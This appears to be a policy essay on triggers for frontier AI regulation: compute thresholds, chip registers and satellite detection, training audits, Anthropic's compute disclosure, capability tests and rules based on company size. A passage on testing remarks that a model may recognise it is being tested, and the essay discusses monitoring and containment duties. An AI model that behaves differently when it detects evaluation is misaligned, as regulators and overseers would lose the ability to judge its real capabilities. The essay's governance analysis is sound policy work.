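All of this assumes the inspector knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent (about 10 megawatts) if nobody tries to hide them. Such a site needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

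The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is therefore about as low as satellites can help enforce. Scher and colleagues would register clusters of more than 16 H100s, a threshold 625 times lower. Running at full 16-bit speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to reach the general cap of 10^24 operations, but only 73 days to reach the post-training cap of 10^23. Real runs are slower, though lower-precision formats can be faster. Small unregistered clusters are still a much bigger problem for the post-training cap than for the general one.

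Distributed training spreads one run across many smaller sites, which weakens any method that depends on finding large ones. Rahman proposes that owners register every cluster above a set computing speed or amount of chip memory.

A register would rely more on sales records than on satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and they think a more thorough search might leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because very few factories can make them. An inspector could use the register to see where to look and how much computing a site could do, and the owner could register without revealing anything about training methods.

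### What auditors would have to see

Only inspectors with access to the company's systems can tell finer categories apart. An auditor can compare the code, data and saved versions of a model with what the company declared. For ordinary training, the auditor could choose two saved versions at random, repeat the training between them on the recorded data and check whether the result matches the later version. Three of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include rerunning declared work, and seven include on-site inspectors.

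Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own attempts, partly at random. An auditor could use the saved attempts to check the update, but would also need evidence that the stated model produced them and that the company kept the failed ones. For distillation, the records would have to identify the teacher model.

Some narrow rules are easy to check with this access. An auditor can look at a training run's settings to see whether the grader receives the model's chain of thought. If a law banned live internet access during training, an inspector could check the network connections without reading any research code. If a law limited pretraining loss, an auditor could quickly measure the loss using the model and a fixed test text, though not from power records. A precise, technical rule can be easier to enforce than one about a company's purpose, provided the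 inspector has inside access.

Inspectors with access to a company's systems would see valuable secrets, and a rival government might use inspections to steal them. Inspectors who depend on the company for access may also be reluctant to offend it, and even diligent ones can examine only the systems they know about. Protecting staff who report breaches therefore matters most for the narrowest categories, because an employee may be the only person who can tell an inspector that a job recorded as routine data generation was really part of a training run.

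A treaty between rivals should be based first on cluster size and total training compute, because checking these requires the least trust. A separate post-training cap is reasonable only if the parties agree to keep saved versions of their models and let inspectors examine them. Domestic law can be more specific, because a regulator can demand the same records and penalise a company that refuses. But legislators who name a training method should specify which records would prove its use and who may inspect them.

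## Rules triggered by capability or company size

Records and inspections only help with the developers and models that a law covers. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The three American state laws and the federal bill all set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

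### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan gave the figure in his reply to Pachocki, and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expanded on it the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

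McCandlish clarified on X that the count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). That rules out the simplest explanation for the low figure, that post-training was left out, but it doesn't settle how Anthropic counted synthetic data. If Anthropic put a model at 7 × 10^25 FLOP but left out another 4 × 10^25 that older models used to write private training text, the total under the European Commission's counting rule would be 1.1 × 10^26.

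Anthropic didn't say which models were above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models took more than 10^26 FLOP and that Opus 5.5 probably did too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less. Nesov had earlier estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26. If the new guess is right, his earlier estimate was at least three times too high, and a regulator who relied on outside estimates could have made the same mistake.

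Anthropic didn't publish a total for any single model or say what number format its chips used. The format doesn't change the legal count, but it affects how much hardware a run needs, because chips perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones. Outsiders can't check the claim, which makes a company that had just listed its shares look good.

The claim does fit an earlier one. Willison (2025) reproduced a March 2025 note in which a writer reported hearing from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that later models would be much bigger. Those models could have been several times bigger and still stayed under the threshold.

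### What it means for laws set at 10^26

If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer under California's SB 53. The larger gap is that a company could train as efficiently as Anthropic, never build a model bigger than Opus, and sell models near the frontier without having any obligations under the law.

That gap should widen as algorithms improve. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated how fast efficiency is rising and got figures higher than, but broadly consistent with, earlier ones. Earlier work had found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate,

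compute needed after *t* months = compute needed now × 2^(−*t*/8)

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.5 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 in about 27 months.

Developers can also use these gains to build stronger models. Nesov guesses that recent advances make each operation about three times as effective, and that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A model equal to Fable 5.0 would then still take 10^26 FLOP today, and a better one would take more. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP might therefore keep catching the strongest models while missing those slightly behind. That is acceptable if the law is aimed at the newest and least understood models, but not if it is aimed at a fixed danger, such as the ability to break into a hospital's network, because a model with that ability is no safer once a stronger one exists.

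backslashN thinks the disclosure is "really bad news" for treaties. Plan A, one proposal for an international agreement, would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. But 10,000 H100 chips, roughly the smallest site satellites can find, could perform 10^26 operations in 116 days at full speed, or about 290 days at a more realistic 40 percent. A site with 1,000 chips, whose cooling equipment looks like a hospital's, could perform 10^25 in the same time. Whether that is dangerous yet depends on what a model of that size can do, and Anthropic hasn't said how far below 10^26 its best small models are.

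### Anthropic's case for 10^25

McCandlish says that Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026, the company proposed covering developers whose models require more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic 2026). A year earlier, Erben and colleagues had recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

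The conditions on company size exclude many companies that could reach the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so a run of 10^25 would cost around $10 million. Many start-ups could afford that, but few could spend $1 billion a year on research.

Covered companies would have to test their models for hacking ability, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen those three risks. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator.

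Anthropic has described the scope in two ways that cover different models. The June framework applies the test to the developer, and its risk reports cover every model the developer serves to the public, plus any substantially riskier model it uses internally. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* instead limits the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a covered company could train a strong model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the rules would not apply to it. The framework's version is therefore better, though it should specify which duties apply to the smaller models.

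McCandlish argues that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. This is plausible. If a rival needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP to match a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25, the rival's model would already be covered, and the lower threshold would add only Anthropic's. The proposal also exempts smaller competitors, so it does not seem intended to burden them.

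### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker (2024) made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones. If governments did use thresholds, she wanted the thresholds to be updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

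Caputo's criticism was about the conditions that had made compute useful. Caputo explains that while progress came from larger pretraining runs, regulators could track the scarce chips and energy to see who was scaling up, and use scaling laws to predict roughly what the resulting models could do.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as an initial filter on much the same grounds as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. Heim and Koessler pointed out that filtering by compute exempts most small projects, but they didn't think compute alone should decide which safeguards a model needs.

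Hooker has turned out largely right about the relationship between compute and ability. The 22-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o on Anthropic's index had little to do with pretraining, and McCandlish says compute now tracks the frontier less closely than people expect. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Tenobrus, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, likewise attributes a large part of the acceleration in AI research to efficiency. Still, the strongest Claude models are probably also the largest. A twofold or threefold difference in compute now seems to be a poor guide to differences in ability, but a hundredfold difference still seems to be a reasonable one.

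This mostly changes the case for a filter rather than refuting it. A filter can safely catch harmless models, because the closer examination that follows will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, since no later step corrects the mistake. The threshold should therefore be well below the level where danger seems likely, and 10^26 is no longer low enough.

The drawback of a low threshold is that it covers many models. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, whereas it estimated that the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released that February. But only 12 developers had made those 33 models, and regulators could supervise 12 companies much more easily than they could keep classifying every model the companies make.

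Under a moving threshold of the kind Hooker favours, covering, say, the top 5 percent of each year's models by compute, a developer wouldn't know before training whether its model would be covered. Ranking models by compute would also pick the wrong ones, whatever the percentage, if strong models came to need less compute than weak ones.

### What a capability test can trigger

The alternative is to measure the danger directly with a capability trigger, which imposes a duty once a model can do something specified, such as give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. In one test described in Frontier Model Forum guidance, novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

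Such a trial is slow, and its result can be hard to interpret. In a hypothetical trial of plausible size, 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 10 to 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of 31. A regulator couldn't tell whether the model had more than doubled the risk or made no difference. Automated question sets are cheaper and give more precise results, but a model that answers virology questions well may be of little help in a laboratory.

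A more basic problem is that test results from the finished model come too late to prevent its training. By then, a thief could steal the weights, and a model that trained with tools may already have affected other people's computers.

Testing saved versions of a model during training shortens the delay before a developer notices a new ability. With ten evenly spaced tests in a 90-day run, an ability can go unnoticed for up to nine days. A developer could in principle also forecast the ability from pretraining loss or from smaller models and stop training before it appears, but nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which of OpenAI's loss levels.

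Rules can still use a late capability result to control what happens next, including further reinforcement learning, use inside the company, release, and training of a successor. The proposal Dario Amodei published on 30 November is best read this way. It would make it possible to block a model's training or deployment when its capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). To block training, officials would need a result from an earlier model or an earlier stage of the same one.

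Anthropic's previous Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar trigger. The company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026, partly because an executive thought unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is an argument for putting a capability trigger into law, where it would bind competitors too, but it doesn't show that the tests themselves had failed.

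Rules triggered by capability also need someone to decide what a test result means. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, according to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Thezvi quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary decisions by officials but takes time, so Anthropic's framework suggests temporary orders for imminent dangers.

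Companies could also satisfy a testing rule without learning much about their models. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that mandatory tests and audits would constrain companies much, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps a separate policy. A developer that wants a lenient result can test briefly, give the model poor tools, or choose an undemanding evaluator. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Capability triggers are therefore most reliable for developers that the regulator already supervises for another reason.

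### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing legal duties on features of the companies that develop the most powerful models, such as how much they spend on AI research and development. The law could then address everything risky such a company does, including how it handles security and uses AI internally, without deciding which of its models qualify.

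Rules triggered by company size suit an industry in which one model's outputs train the next. A company that merges ten models, or moves computation from training into data generation, doesn't change its size. Size can be judged by revenue and spending, which accountants already measure. Companies also change more slowly than training methods, so a law based on company size should need fewer revisions.

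The main objection to rules based on company size is that a small company may build a dangerous model. In December 2024 DeepSeek estimated that the chip time for the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which supports measuring a company's total spending instead of the cost of one run. But the total could still be far below $1 billion. A rule based on revenue would be even less effective, because it would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

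Defenders of rules based on company size can reply that small companies usually reach a given ability after large ones, so regulators will already have seen its dangers. This is probably true most of the time, and the delay gives society a chance to prepare. But it doesn't stop a small company's model from doing harm, especially if the company releases the weights.

A company trigger used alone would also cover too much. A retailer that spends $1 billion a year on sales-forecasting software would meet a spending test without making any model that raises concern. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by requiring both a large model and a large company, but each added condition exempts some developers. A start-up that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and spent $300 million a year on research would have no obligations under the proposal.

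Lawmakers can instead use company size to decide how heavy the duties are, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do. The problem for small firms then depends mostly on where the lightest duties begin.

### Keeping the triggers current

Any trigger based on a number will need revision, and existing laws provide for this differently. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's thresholds itself, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. Even if the department recommended 10^25 in January 2027 and the legislature agreed that year, the new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, it would fall by a factor of 2.8 during that year. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the threshold, which is the wrong direction if McCandlish is right.

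Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. It also wants safeguards against giving the agency too much discretion, since an official who can lower a threshold at will can use it against a company the government dislikes. A sensible compromise would let the agency change the compute threshold within limits set by the legislature, perhaps between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and require it to publish its evidence.

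The EU can also designate a smaller model directly, without changing any threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, contrasts this power with the American bills. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. The provider can later ask for a reassessment.

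Designation is the only existing power that could bring a low-compute model under the rules before lawmakers or officials change the threshold. Somebody first has to notice the model, which is easier in the EU because providers of ordinary general-purpose models must already keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. American states have no equivalent lower tier. An official must also be willing to designate the model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi makes a related complaint about the FRONTIER Act, which gives enforcement to one Under Secretary and bars the states from acting if that person isn't interested.

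### A layered design

These triggers work better together, because the amount of compute is known early, company size is easy to verify, and capability tests measure the danger most directly. A law could use compute and company size to identify developers, then attach specific duties to their activities. The figures below come mostly from Anthropic's proposal, and the duties are based on the problems described in earlier sections.

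| Layer | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A company plans to take a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, counting all stages and inherited weights | Notice before the run; records of compute, data and source models |
| Full supervision | A registered company earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research; or the regulator designates any company because of a model's abilities | Tests and reports on its strongest models, released or internal, whatever their compute |
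| Duties for particular activities | A supervised company trains on scores, gives a model access to other computers, or builds one model from another | Checks on rewards; containment and monitoring; records of ancestry and tests of the changed model |
| Permission to continue | Tests during and after training reach a set level | Stronger safeguards, or a halt until they exist |

Technique-specific wording appears only in the third layer, so a drafting mistake there would remove a duty but leave the developer under supervision. If "training on scores" turned out to exclude some new method, the company would still have to test the resulting model, and the regulator could correct the wording later. If the law instead used reinforcement learning to decide which companies it covered, the same mistake would exempt the company from the whole law.

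Suppose a large developer trains a leading model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Laws with a 10^26 threshold would not cover the model, but under the rules described here the developer would have to register the run, and its size would bring full supervision. If its next model matched the first with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its duties would continue because they apply to the developer. A company that had never crossed 10^25 could train the same model without telling anyone. The rules would cover that company only if it were designated, probably after release.

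If a company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a two-year-old model made with 3 × 10^25, the total of 5 × 10^25 is half of California's threshold. A limit on pretraining loss would not register the added training. The layered design would cover the run regardless of the base model's age, so a large company would have to check the run's rewards, test saved versions, and contain the model if it used tools.

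The result is less certain if the base model came from another company that never published its compute. The new developer couldn't calculate the total, so the law would need a default, such as treating any base model with unknown compute as already above the threshold. Many small companies would then have to register when they adapted an open model, unless the law also exempted minor changes. If that exemption covered all changes below a minimum amount of compute, it would include a short training run that adds one dangerous skill. This matters little for supervised companies, because the reward checks apply to their runs of any length, but it leaves a gap for small companies outside supervision.

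A start-up uses distillation to train a student model with 3 × 10^10 active parameters on 10^13 tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A large company's model, with 4 × 10^11 active parameters, generated 10^12 of those tokens, which took another 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP is about a quarter of the registration threshold, and the start-up is far too small to meet the company-size test. Both tests would therefore miss the student even if it had learned its teacher's skill at hacking.

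The large company may still notice the copying. Anthropic's framework would create channels for covered developers to report distillation attacks, which are attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers without permission. A regulator with such a report could find the start-up, test its student model and designate the start-up. This wouldn't work if the start-up bought the answers in small batches through many accounts, or ran an openly released teacher model on its own chips.

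Even a prompt designation can fail if the start-up has published the weights, because copies will survive any order to remove them. thezvi argues that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish open models regardless of their abilities. Lowering the registration threshold to 10^24 would catch this student and many harmless projects. A narrower remedy would require a short safety test before anyone published a model that matched a supervised company's model on standard benchmarks. A firm could avoid the test by not running the benchmarks, so the site hosting the weights would have to run them.
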